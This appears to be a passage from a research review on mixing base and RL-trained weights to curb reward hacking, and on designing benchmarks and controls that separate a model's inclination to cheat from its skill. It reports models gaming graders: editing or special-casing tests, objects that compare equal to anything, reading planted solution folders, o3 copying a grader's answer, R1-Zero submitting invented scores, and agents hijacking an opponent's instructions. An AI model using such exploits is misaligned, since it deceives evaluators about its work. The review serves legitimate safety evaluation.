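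On its own, the agent resolved 44.0% of the problems, taking about 175 steps per problem and writing about 250 tokens of reasoning per step. The reasoning model resolved 0.2%, writing 1,800 tokens per step and stopping after nine steps.

At the best setting, simply adding the reasoning changes raised the resolved rate slightly, to 47.6%. But the agent took only 87 steps, half as many as before, and wrote more than three times as much at each one. With a somewhat larger share of the reasoning weights, the length of its reasoning rose sharply toward the 81,920-token response limit, the agent stopped interacting with the repository, and its score collapsed. Earlier increases in the share had often barely changed the length, so a developer tuning the mixture would have had little warning.

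An agent that spends its whole budget on a single thought never opens the test file, looks for a password or tampers with a scorer. An evaluator who counts incidents per run will record none for this agent, much like the stalled runs in BAITBENCH. The problem is less obvious with the best mixture, which solves more tasks than the original agent and so would pass an ordinary capability check, but takes half as many actions and has fewer chances to come across an exploit. An evaluator comparing values of λ should log the number of steps and the reason each run ended, and should not count truncated runs as well-behaved.

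Wang and colleagues traced the collapse to the agent's habit of switching between thinking and acting. They recorded the agent's activations around the markers where it switches, then removed every component of the reasoning update that would have changed those activations. This version resolved 51.2% of the problems in 178 steps. It also made more searches before its first edit, 25.3 compared with 19.5. Without the removal step, most of the improvement disappeared.

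Ordinary dilution is probably less prone to this failure if the base model can already work as an agent, because the base and RL-trained models then switch between thinking and acting in similar ways. The risk is greater with a raw pretrained base or one trained on few tool calls. M2A doesn't show how mixing affects cheating, because Wang and colleagues deleted the repositories' history before testing so that no agent could look up the official fix.

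### Shifting a behavior between two RL models

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that mixing can change behavior while leaving overall competence alone. They trained six models on competitive programming, each with a reward of different strictness. Five of the rewards used only tests with inputs shorter than a limit, which ranged from 100 to 1,000,000 characters, and the sixth used every test.

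Zheng and colleagues then ran all the models on the same complete tests, ordered by input size, and labeled each program by its first failure. The possible failures were exceeding the time or memory limit, giving a wrong answer or crashing, and being impossible to parse. On hard problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the 1,000-character limit ran out of time or memory in 17.3% of attempts and gave wrong answers in 37.5%. For the model trained on all tests, the figures were 8.7% and 49.0%. The solve rate hardly differed between levels of strictness, so stricter training mainly changed how the models failed.

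The change also appears on individual problems. In 43.7% of the cases where the model with the loosest tests ran out of time or memory, the model with the strictest tests gave a wrong answer instead. Plausibly, the strict model tries an efficient algorithm and gets it wrong, while the loose model uses a slow one.

Mixing the weights of a loose and a strict model produced the same trade. As the strict model's share, α, rose from 0 to 1, the mixed models wrote fewer slow programs and more wrong ones, while the solve rate stayed nearly flat. Values of α below 0 or above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two models, and the solve rate stayed nearly flat as far out as −0.5 and 1.5. At more extreme values, the models ran out of tokens before finishing, format errors rose sharply and the solve rate fell. The range of α that avoided these failures was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

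Both ends of this path are RL models, so these results don't show that the solve rate would stay flat if a developer mixed an RL model with base weights.

The behavior is also a mild form of reward hacking. A model that writes a slow program may have failed to find a fast one, which doesn't require any awareness of a gap in the reward. Some of the "slow" programs were also wrong. Zheng and colleagues reran the "slow" programs with 100 times the usual time limit and had another model judge the ones that remained unclear. They moved between 5% and 32% of them to the wrong-answer group, depending on the setting, and the trade was still present after this correction.

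A flat average can also hide large changes in which problems a model solves. Zheng and colleagues tested 123 hard problems at values of α from −2 to 3, with ten attempts at each. The models solved 24.4% of the problems at every value, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% only at some values. Luck accounts for part of this, since a model with a 10% chance per attempt would solve a problem at least once in ten tries only 65% of the time. But luck alone would not explain why neighboring values of α shared more than 80% of their solved problems while the most distant ones shared about 55%.

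Two mixtures with equal average scores may be good at different things. If a diluted model matched its RL model's overall solve rate but cheated less on one group of tasks, it might have lost skill on that group and gained it elsewhere. Problem-by-problem results would show this if each problem had enough attempts to distinguish a real change from chance.

### Habits and skills in different parts of the network

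Changing λ affects every layer, but behavior seems to depend on some layers more than others. Zheng and colleagues found that the difference between their loose and strict models was spread almost evenly over nearly all of the network's 64 layers. Yet copying only the middle half of the layers from one model into the other transferred the full change in behavior, and a block of eight layers accounted for about half of it. The first and last quarters had little effect.

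Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, mixing some parts at λ = 0.8 and leaving the rest at their Instruct values. Mixing only the last two thirds of the layers kept explicit thinking in every answer, but the AIME'25 average fell from 80.5 to 69.5. Mixing any single third produced thinking in at most 31% of answers.

They also mixed the two main components of each layer separately. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position by itself. When they left attention at its Instruct values, the model still produced thinking, but the average fell to 71.5. Leaving the feed-forward parts unmixed instead reduced the share of answers with thinking from 99.95% to 0.68% and the average to 51.9. Pass@64 was still 90.0, one problem lower than for the full mixture.

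In this last result, the habit clearly disappeared while most of the skill remained accessible. A developer may therefore be able to weaken a bad habit by mixing base weights into only part of a network. But the average fell by nearly 29 points, so an evaluator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had become much less capable.

### Subtracting a behavior on purpose

A more selective method than dilution is to change the weights only along the direction in weight space that corresponds to one behavior. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes finding this direction with two small fine-tuning runs, one that teaches the behavior and one that teaches its opposite. Subtracting the second run's weight changes from the first's cancels much of what the runs have in common, such as the format of the answers. Adding the difference to another model's weights strengthens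 the behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies this method to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to misalignment. In models fine-tuned for a particular task, the method reduced sycophancy that fine-tuning had introduced and partly restored refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, while keeping the task gains. Activation steering, which alters the network's activations as it runs, changed behavior on unfamiliar inputs less before general abilities began to decline.

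A developer would want these results from dilution, but the method gets them by isolating the behavior first. It also deals with behaviors that take little skill, such as flattering a user. o3's search for the scorer's answer, however, drew on much of the same ability as honest programming, so removing the direction for an elaborate exploit without affecting that ability might be much harder.

### From a raw base to a finished assistant

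Researchers have usually mixed weights toward a pre-training or pre-RL checkpoint for reasons other than reducing misbehavior. According to Hu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues averaged weights from before and after RLHF and judged the resulting models by their accuracy on other tasks and how well they predicted held-out text, but did not examine how confident the models were.

Hu and colleagues filled this gap by mixing pretrained models with their official instruct versions. They mainly mixed along an arc between the two sets of weights, and found similar trade-offs with straight averaging. They measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Post-training had made the instruct models far more confident without making them more accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it raised Gemma-3-12B's calibration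 error from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy slipped from 42.4% to 39.8%.

Intermediate mixtures recovered much of the calibration and were sometimes more accurate than either parent. For the 12B and 27B Gemma models, the best mixture beat the instruct model on MMLU-Pro by more than four percentage points, typically with λ around 0.4 to 0.5. Competence therefore doesn't have to fall as λ drops, though this depends on the task. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, replacing the Instruct parent with the raw pretrained model left AIME'25 pass@64 at 93.3 but cut the average from 80.5 to 67.7.

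The safety results are more directly relevant. Hu and colleagues mixed Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B each with its own base model, then tested the mixtures for toxic text and for hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for building weapons. As the base model's share grew, toxicity rose while the scores for hazardous knowledge stayed stable. A change in disposition should produce this pattern, though here the change was for the worse.

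Mixing in base weights removes safeguards such as refusals as readily as it removes bad habits such as reward hacking. How much safety training could be lost depends on the model used at λ = 0. A raw pretrained base has had none, while the checkpoint from just before RL lacks only whatever RL added. A developer who dilutes a model to reduce reward hacking should test refusals and other safeguards at the same value of λ, since a lower rate of reward hacking doesn't show whether they still work.

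When the weights were extrapolated past the instruct model, IFEval accuracy fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2. Zheng and colleagues could go to α = 1.5 with little harm, presumably because their two models differed much less. How far weights can be mixed without harm has to be measured for each pair of models.

### Other ways to stay near the starting model

Some experiments that keep a model near its starting point during training report both hacking and task performance, but studies of weight mixing have rarely reported both.

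The common tool for limiting hacking is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. An ordinary KL penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a strong one could reduce hacking just by preventing the model from learning much. A fall in hacking is better evidence that the penalty affected hacking specifically if the model has still improved at the task.

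Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behavior under other instructions. Training that alters the default persona should therefore have widespread effects. To prevent this, they add a KL penalty designed to preserve a reference persona. In RL, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

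A failure to learn the task can't explain that result, but the result doesn't show whether the models could have carried out the hacks. They might have known how and declined, or never practiced the hacks enough to become good at them.

In the same work, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts to show one of four behaviors, including reward hacking. The further a training prompt's persona was from the default, the more the behavior tended to stay confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). A diluted model that behaves well under a generic prompt might therefore still cheat under its RL training prompt, so the comparison should include both prompts.

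*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a low hacking rate can be misleading by itself. The experiments applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised training on examples that included hacks. The paper compares several remedies: penalizing hacks that a detector caught during RL, changing the instructions in the training prompt, and removing the hacks from the supervised data.

All of them kept hacking below 20%, but true reward, which measures whether the model really solved the task, varied widely. It fell to zero with the stricter prompt and settled near 40% with the more lenient one. With the penalty, it recovered and kept improving. Filtering the data led to almost no hacking and a true reward of about 0.78. An evaluator who measured only hacking would not have distinguished the model whose true reward fell to zero from the two that did well.

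Raising the penalty also lowered the hacking rate on tasks outside the training set, from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a set of LeetCode problems. None of these experiments mixed weights, but a weight-mixing experiment could easily make the same comparison by reporting the true success rate next to the hacking rate for each value of λ.

### The missing measurement

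No published study seems to have tracked reward hacking or power-seeking as base weights are gradually mixed with RL-trained weights, while measuring capability separately at each mixture. Some studies compare a model before and after RL, but don't test the mixtures in between.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies two models that had already gone through character training, one on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. Further RL then rewarded both models for hacking. The paper measures hacking on ImpossibleBench, and measures programming ability on the original tasks with the contradictory tests fixed.

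Before this RL, both models rarely hacked on the LiveCodeBench version of the tasks. Afterwards, the rates were 52% for the model with assigned rules and 13% for the other. Ordinary coding RL, on tasks not deliberately made hackable, led to rates of only 0.5% and 6.4%. Most of the hacking therefore came from the reward for hacking rather than from the RL recipe alone.

RL that rewarded hacking improved performance on the original LiveCodeBench tasks but lowered it on the original SWE-bench tasks, which involve real code repositories. If someone diluted these models with base weights, the LiveCodeBench results would be hard to interpret, because hacking and programming skill had risen together and would probably fall together. The SWE-bench results could be clearer. If dilution reduced hacking there while honest performance recovered, a general loss of programming skill could not explain the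 drop in hacking, although the model might still have become worse at the particular steps that a hack requires.

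## Tasks and comparison models matched for difficulty and competence

A task that offers an exploit has two difficulties: how hard the task is to solve honestly, and how hard the exploit is to find and carry out. Dilution can change both difficulties for a model, and the two changes have opposite effects on its cheating rate. In a fair comparison between a diluted model and its RL model, both difficulties must be about equal for the two models.

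Several benchmarks control for one of these difficulties. Their designers used them to compare ordinary models, not models with mixed weights, so the numbers below apply to dilution only by analogy. The task designs would work on any model.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Making honest success impossible for every model is the surest way to equalize honest difficulty. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repository problems from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. A "one-off" change gives a single test a wrong expected value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input.

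The prompt told agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

In the formula c = d·(1−s), honest success s is zero on an impossible task, so the choice rate c equals the underlying inclination d. In the earlier invented example, dilution halved the inclination, but the choice rate on ordinary tasks rose. On impossible tasks, the same two models would have choice rates of 50% and 25%, which would show the drop in inclination. This works only if both models notice that honest work has failed.

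The exploits still vary in difficulty. Some agents edited the tests, which takes little skill. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected value, built objects that compare equal to anything, or counted calls to a function so that it could return a different result the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of these four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. If dilution left a model unable to use the more elaborate methods and it didn't switch to editing tests, its cheating rate would fall without any change in its inclination to cheat.

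A pass also requires the other tests in the suite to succeed, so an agent that writes a special case for the one false test usually still has to fix the real bug. The cheating rate therefore partly reflects ordinary programming skill, and a diluted model that can no longer fix the bug will score as more honest.

This may explain why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that were easier in the original benchmark. They suggest that even an agent trying to cheat may need longer to understand a complicated codebase. To compare models across values of λ, an evaluator could leave the tests editable, since editing them is the easiest exploit, and log every edit whether or not the run passes.

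### Exploits that take little skill

The opposite approach is to make the exploit so easy that even a much weaker model can use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder named "admin" to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1, which cover programming and other command-line work. The folder contains the reference solution and the tests, with a note meant to signal that agents should stay out. Background software logs any access to the planted files, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behavior.

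They ran five models under five prompts. The table gives, for three of those prompts, the share of tasks on which each model opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
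| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Opening a file takes one command, so a low hacking rate here is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill in carrying out the exploit. In the runs with the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so a diluted model that stalls later would often still have had an opportunity to hack.

Whether a model notices the folder is harder to control. The prompt that forbids reading the folder also names it, so the model is sure to know about it, but this prompt reduces most of the rates to zero, so those rates can't be usefully compared. Naming the folder without forbidding the model to read it would avoid this problem, but a model might take the mention as permission, as may have happened in the Wordle experiment where the prompt gave the file's location.

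The log also counts every access the same way. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, which contained a full reference solution, then disclosed this to the user in its final report and offered to redo the work without the tests. That is a milder failing than silently copying the answer, so a comparison across λ should count the two separately.

This design doesn't control for how hard the tasks are to solve legitimately. Roth and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long models took to solve them legitimately and found that agents tended to hack more on the harder ones. More tasks are hard for a diluted model, so it might open the folder more often than the RL model even if it is no more inclined to do so.

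The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* take a little more skill to exploit, because they lie in the data instead of in a file. An agent must improve a model's predictions on a public test set, and the benchmark's designers then score the result on hidden data. In one task, rows from the same source, such as a single user, appear in both the training and the test data, so the agent can look up that source's past values instead of predicting new ones. In another, test rows have near-copies in the training data with the same target value. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so the agent can score reliably above 50% only by fitting the public labels themselves.

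Across seven agents, judges counted 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the task with no pattern. The 16.3% figure is not directly comparable with the other two because the judges were told not to count reading the test labels as hacking unless the submitted solution used them. A prompt forbidding such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

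An agent can exploit these shortcuts unintentionally. A standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows will copy the near-duplicates automatically, and the judges could count a submission as hacking if it did much worse on hidden data, even if its code contained no deliberate exploit. For six of the seven agents, another judge found signs that the agent had recognized the shortcut in at least 88% of its hacking runs. Kimi K2.5, which also stalled most often, showed no such signs in 47% of its 34 hacking runs. A diluted agent might resemble Kimi, with more of its hacking runs being accidental.

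Dataset size could help with matching. The hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, though it didn't fall on the task with shared sources. The *BAITBENCH* paper suggests that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. An evaluator could therefore give a diluted agent more rows until it predicts as well as the RL model does with fewer, as long as the shortcut doesn't become harder to find in the larger dataset.

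### The same exploits beside harder work

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (RHB) keeps the exploits the same and varies how much honest work the task needs. Its main tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which an agent can attempt separately or as a chain.

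Solving one log task honestly means filtering a 50-megabyte file, which takes about eight tool calls. An o3 run found an index that belonged to the grader and copied the answer in two calls. In a machine learning task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

Fixed rules classify the exploits from logs of every command and file access. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 94% of the flags, and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

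Every step comes in a standard and a hard variant. The hard one may have two to ten times as much data, misleading files, tighter limits on time and memory, or additional hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models:

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
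|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
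| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The pattern across models is statistically significant, although the smallest increases are not significant on their own. Exploit rates also jumped when chains reached five steps, the first length that includes a step whose result the agent cannot check.

The exploits may not be equally easy in both variants. For example, stricter checks on output format in the harder variant could block some of them. If so, the table understates how much task difficulty encourages cheating.

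Harder tasks brought more cheating in RHB and less in ImpossibleBench. These results are largely consistent once we separate the difficulty of honest work from the difficulty of the exploit. In RHB, a harder task makes honest work less attractive without making the exploit harder. In ImpossibleBench, honest work fails at every level, so extra difficulty can only make the exploit harder. Dilution could make honest work less attractive and the exploit harder at the same time, so neither trend predicts its effect on cheating.

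### Two siblings with similar scores

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the pair in the table that most resembles a base model and its RL model. DeepSeek built both on the same 671-billion-parameter pretrained model. V3's further training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, while for R1-Zero DeepSeek applied RL directly to the pretrained model. They succeed at similar rates, 77.8% and 81.2%, but V3 exploits on 0.6% of tasks (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero on 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero's exploit rate is at least 11 percentage points higher than V3's in all four task families.

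Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in all of their later training, not only in whether they had RL. It therefore does not establish that RL changed the models' disposition and left their competence alone. V3's fine-tuning, for example, may have discouraged exploits that the raw model would have used. R1-Zero also wasn't trained from V3, so V3 is not the base model whose weights would be used to dilute it.

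The success rates may also be less similar than they look. RHB scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run that copies the right answer counts as both a success and an exploit. If both rates cover the same runs, between 67.3% and 81.2% of R1-Zero's runs were correct and free of exploits, compared with at least 77.2% of V3's.

Similar overall success would not show that V3 and R1-Zero are equally good at finding exploits. V3 mainly exploited leaked information, while R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. This difference could reflect R1-Zero's greater willingness to cheat, or the long reasoning that RL taught it.

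The gap also depends heavily on task difficulty. R1-Zero's exploit rate is 23 times V3's on the standard variants but less than six times V3's on the hard ones, even though the difference grows from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points. A claim that dilution cut cheating "by 95%" would similarly mean little without information on how hard the tasks were.

### What impossible tasks measure

Researchers disagree about how to interpret scores on impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues present the cheating rate on ImpossibleBench as a measure of propensity. Thaman argues that ImpossibleBench measures a capability for fabrication, and that RHB measures propensity because its tasks have honest solutions that the agent could choose.

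The effect of prompts is good evidence for Zhong and colleagues' view. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. When agents were given a way to flag a faulty task and quit, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. A change of wording doesn't remove the skill needed to cheat, so most of these drops must come from a lower willingness to cheat.

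But those experiments compare a model with itself. Thaman's objection has more force when two models differ in skill, because the cheating rate counts only cheats that pass. On an impossible task the rate is roughly n·d·e, where n is the chance of noticing the exploit, d is the inclination to use it, and e is the chance of making it work. Changing the prompt mostly changes d, while dilution may also change n and e. A diluted model's lower score on ImpossibleBench is therefore ambiguous in the way Thaman describes.

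RHB has the same problem, because R1-Zero had to read and understand the checker to fool it, and a model that failed to do so would look honest. An honest alternative makes cheating more clearly a choice, but it doesn't equalize the skill needed to cheat.

The benchmarks also rank models differently. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, another benchmark of reward hacking in programming. Each cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks and on at most 2% of EvilGenie's. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted folder most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

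The earlier games study by Roth and colleagues found similar inconsistency within a single benchmark. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution file but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast read the file in 56.3% of runs and exploited the bug in 32%. Some planted bugs were easier to find or use than others, which probably explains part of the variation.

Scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for comparing models across λ. If the RL model cheats on every task, dilution could considerably weaken the inclination to cheat before the rate fell. A model that cheats in none of 100 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 3%. It makes sense to test the RL model first and keep the tasks on which it sometimes cheats. The sweep also needs several kinds of exploit, with a separate rate for each, because the rate for one kind is weak evidence of the rate for another.

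Similar designs could work for power-seeking. Instead of an impossible task and a planted file, the agent would get a task it cannot finish with its permissions and a password in plain view. The two-player games in the earlier study by Roth and colleagues come close to this. They included a file whose contents the system added to the opponent's instructions, so an agent that wrote to it could try to control the other player. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4% of runs, while none of the other eleven models exceeded 6%. This exploit would therefore suit only a sweep that starts from an RL model that uses it often, as Gemini did.

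### Matching items across values of λ

The benchmarks above can supply tasks, but an evaluator still has to match them to the models. The first step is to measure how often each model succeeds honestly on each item, at every value of λ in the sweep. This requires a version of the item without the exploit. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated would bias the estimate, because if a model cheats mostly when it is losing, the remaining runs are disproportionately those that were going well. The hack-free win rate in the games study has this weakness.

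RHB suggests that exploits can be closed without changing the task much. Thaman removed access to the grader's files, protected the grading code, randomized some outputs and checked each step. Together, these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Next, the evaluator picks a target rate of honest success, say 50%, and selects for each model the items on which it comes close to that rate. The diluted model will get easier items than the RL model.

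These selections need checking on fresh attempts, because some items will have been selected by luck. Suppose a diluted model's true success rate is 30% on every item in the pool. With eight attempts per item, it will succeed at least four times on about 19% of them. An evaluator who selected those items would believe that the model succeeds on them at least half the time, but on new attempts its success rate would regress to the mean of 30%.

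The error would also bias the comparison. A strong RL model's items near 50% will include some on which it was unlucky, so its true success rate on them is higher than measured, while the diluted model's is lower than measured. The models would seem matched, but the diluted model would fail more often and might cheat more for that reason alone. The remedy is to drop items whose success rate misses the target on a second set of attempts, then use a third set to estimate the success rate on the remaining items.

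The evaluator runs both models on the versions with the exploit only after this matching. In the invented example, the RL model has an inclination of 0.5 and the diluted model has one of 0.25. On items matched at 50% honest success, they would choose the exploit 25% and 12.5% of the time. These rates correctly reflect the halved inclination, whereas the rates on identical ordinary tasks were 10% and 15%.

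Matching by success holds the pressure from failure constant but lets the items differ, and easier items may have easier exploits. So the evaluator should repeat the comparison on identical items. There the task and the exploit are the same for both models, and honest success is free to vary. Each comparison covers a weakness of the other:

- If the diluted model cheats less in both, neither a difference in honest success nor a difference between the items can easily explain the drop. It could still have lost the skill that the exploit needs, unless the exploit is as simple as opening a file.
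- If it cheats less on matched items but not on identical ones, its inclination has probably fallen while more frequent failure pushes the other way.
- If it cheats less only on identical items, the exploits there may have become too hard for it, and the easier exploits among its matched items may still be within reach.

Both models may also happen to succeed honestly at the same rate on some identical items. These items control for difficulty and competence at once, but there may be few of them, and they are unusual because dilution didn't affect them. Matching the average score over a whole benchmark isn't a substitute, because Zheng and colleagues' mixtures differed so much in which problems they solved.

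*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a similar method to compare base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics. One of its measures of reliability covers only problems on which both models finish at least seven of eight attempts, so that answers cut off by the length limit don't distort the result. For one of the RL-trained models, only ten problems met this condition, which shows how much matching can shrink the sample. The paper doesn't measure misbehavior or mix weights.

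Ten items would be far too few to compare cheating rates. Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 200 independent runs per model. Repeated runs of the same item are not fully independent, so a comparison that reuses items needs more runs.

### An early checkpoint with the same score

Even with matched items, a developer can't tell whether dilution does anything that less training wouldn't. To find out, the developer can compare the diluted model with an earlier checkpoint from the same RL run with the same honest success rate. The developer needs to measure that rate on tasks without exploits, because the training reward may include credit for hacks.

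If the diluted model cheats less than the early checkpoint, mixing has removed cheating with less loss of skill than stopping early would have. If the two cheat equally, the developer could have skipped the mixing and kept the earlier checkpoint. If the diluted model cheats more, mixing has removed the skill gained late in training but left more of the cheating than stopping early would have.

None of these results alone separates disposition from capability. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, sustained hacking took 164 steps of RL to appear, so an earlier checkpoint might not have discovered the exploit, whereas the diluted model comes partly from a model that used it. Testing both on an exploit that needs no discovery, such as a file mentioned in the prompt, would make the comparison fairer.

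*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this control, but it measured forgetting rather than misbehavior. The researchers instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, trained it with RLHF, and mixed the weights from before and after RLHF. They compared mixing with early stopping, penalizing distance from the starting weights, and several other methods. As RLHF went on, reward rose while translation and reading comprehension got worse. Mixing gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives.

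That result counts against treating a diluted model as just an earlier stage of training. Checkpoints lie along the curved path that training took, while mixtures lie on the straight line between its ends. Models with the same reward on the two paths may have kept different abilities. It is an open question whether they would also differ in how much they cheat.

*RL's Razor* (2025) also compares models at similar performance, some trained on a new task with RL and others with supervised fine-tuning. The RL models forgot less of what they knew before. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the base model on the new task. Two models with the same score can therefore have quite different KL divergences from the base, so reporting this value for both the diluted model and the checkpoint would be worthwhile.

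Models with equal scores can also differ in capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 further with RL, in some runs with random rewards. A later checkpoint responded better to the training than an earlier one, although both had started with the same score. The diluted model could likewise match the score of the early checkpoint it is compared with, yet recover its old skills much faster with a little more training.

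### An RL model weakened in other ways

For another comparison, the evaluator can make the full RL model worse at its tasks without mixing in base weights. This can be done by adding random noise to the weights or by quantizing them, which means storing each one with fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for example). The aim is to match the diluted model's honest success rate. If the diluted model cheats less only because it is generally weaker, this damaged RL model should cheat less too.

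If the damaged model cheats as rarely as the diluted one, general weakness could account for the whole drop, and there is no reason to think dilution changed the model's inclination to cheat. If the damaged model still cheats at nearly its old rate, the diluted model must have lost something more specific. This could be the inclination or a skill that RL taught and the exploit requires. Repeating the test with an exploit that takes almost no skill would help distinguish the two.

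The damaged model might also cheat more than the undamaged RL model, because it fails at honest work more often. A drop in the diluted model's cheating would then be more impressive than it looks, since it occurred despite the same pressure to cheat.

An evaluator can match random noise to dilution by the size of the weight change or by the drop in performance, and the two methods test different things. At a given λ, dilution moves the RL model's weights by (1−λ)·‖θ_RL − θ_base‖, where the bars stand for the length of the difference between the two sets of weights. Adding random noise of the same length tests whether any change of that size would reduce cheating. If that noise barely hurts performance, the evaluator needs more of it to bring the score down to the diluted model's.

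*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares the effects of quantization on safety behavior with those of other weight changes of equal size. It cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who found that real 4-bit quantization reversed more refusals than expected from random noise, and that it reversed the model's weakest refusals. Two kinds of weight change can therefore affect behavior differently even when they are the same size.

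Damage can also change disposition directly. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compressing a model may weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests or unintentionally strengthen it. A quantized RL model that cheats less may therefore have become more cautious instead of less able. One damaged model isn't enough to test this, but several noisy versions with different random seeds, plus at least one quantized version, would show whether models with the same score also cheat at similar rates. If their rates differ widely, general weakness has no single effect on cheating, and the comparison can't show how much of the diluted model's drop in cheating is due to weakness.

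Nobody appears to have published either control for a diluted model's reward hacking or power-seeking. Both would take much less compute than RL itself, because damaging the weights requires no training and a developer who saved checkpoints during the RL run already has the early models.

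## Measuring what a diluted model can do when it tries

Even on tasks matched for difficulty, a diluted model may cheat less only because it can no longer carry out the exploit. The simplest test is to ask it to cheat. An evaluator runs each task with two prompts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an exploit does no harm. One prompt contains only the task. The other also tells the model that the checker has a flaw and asks the model to find and exploit it. The model's success rate when asked to cheat estimates its capability, and its exploit rate when given only the task estimates its disposition to cheat.

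### Reading the two rates together

As λ falls, each rate can fall or hold steady, which gives four outcomes:

| Instructed rate | Ordinary rate | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| holds | falls | The model can still cheat but does so less often, which points to disposition |
| falls | falls | Lost skill may explain some or all of the drop |
| falls | holds | The model has lost some exploits but still uses the easy ones, or it chooses to cheat more often |
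| holds | holds | Dilution has changed neither by this value of λ |

If only the ordinary rate falls, the diluted model may still have lost some capability, because the instruction that permits cheating also reveals that a flaw exists. A model that had become worse at noticing flaws would do badly in ordinary runs but could still do well when told to look for one. To check for this, the evaluator can ask the model after an ordinary run to list ways the checker could be fooled. If the diluted model lists as many as the RL model, it probably hasn't lost the ability to spot them.

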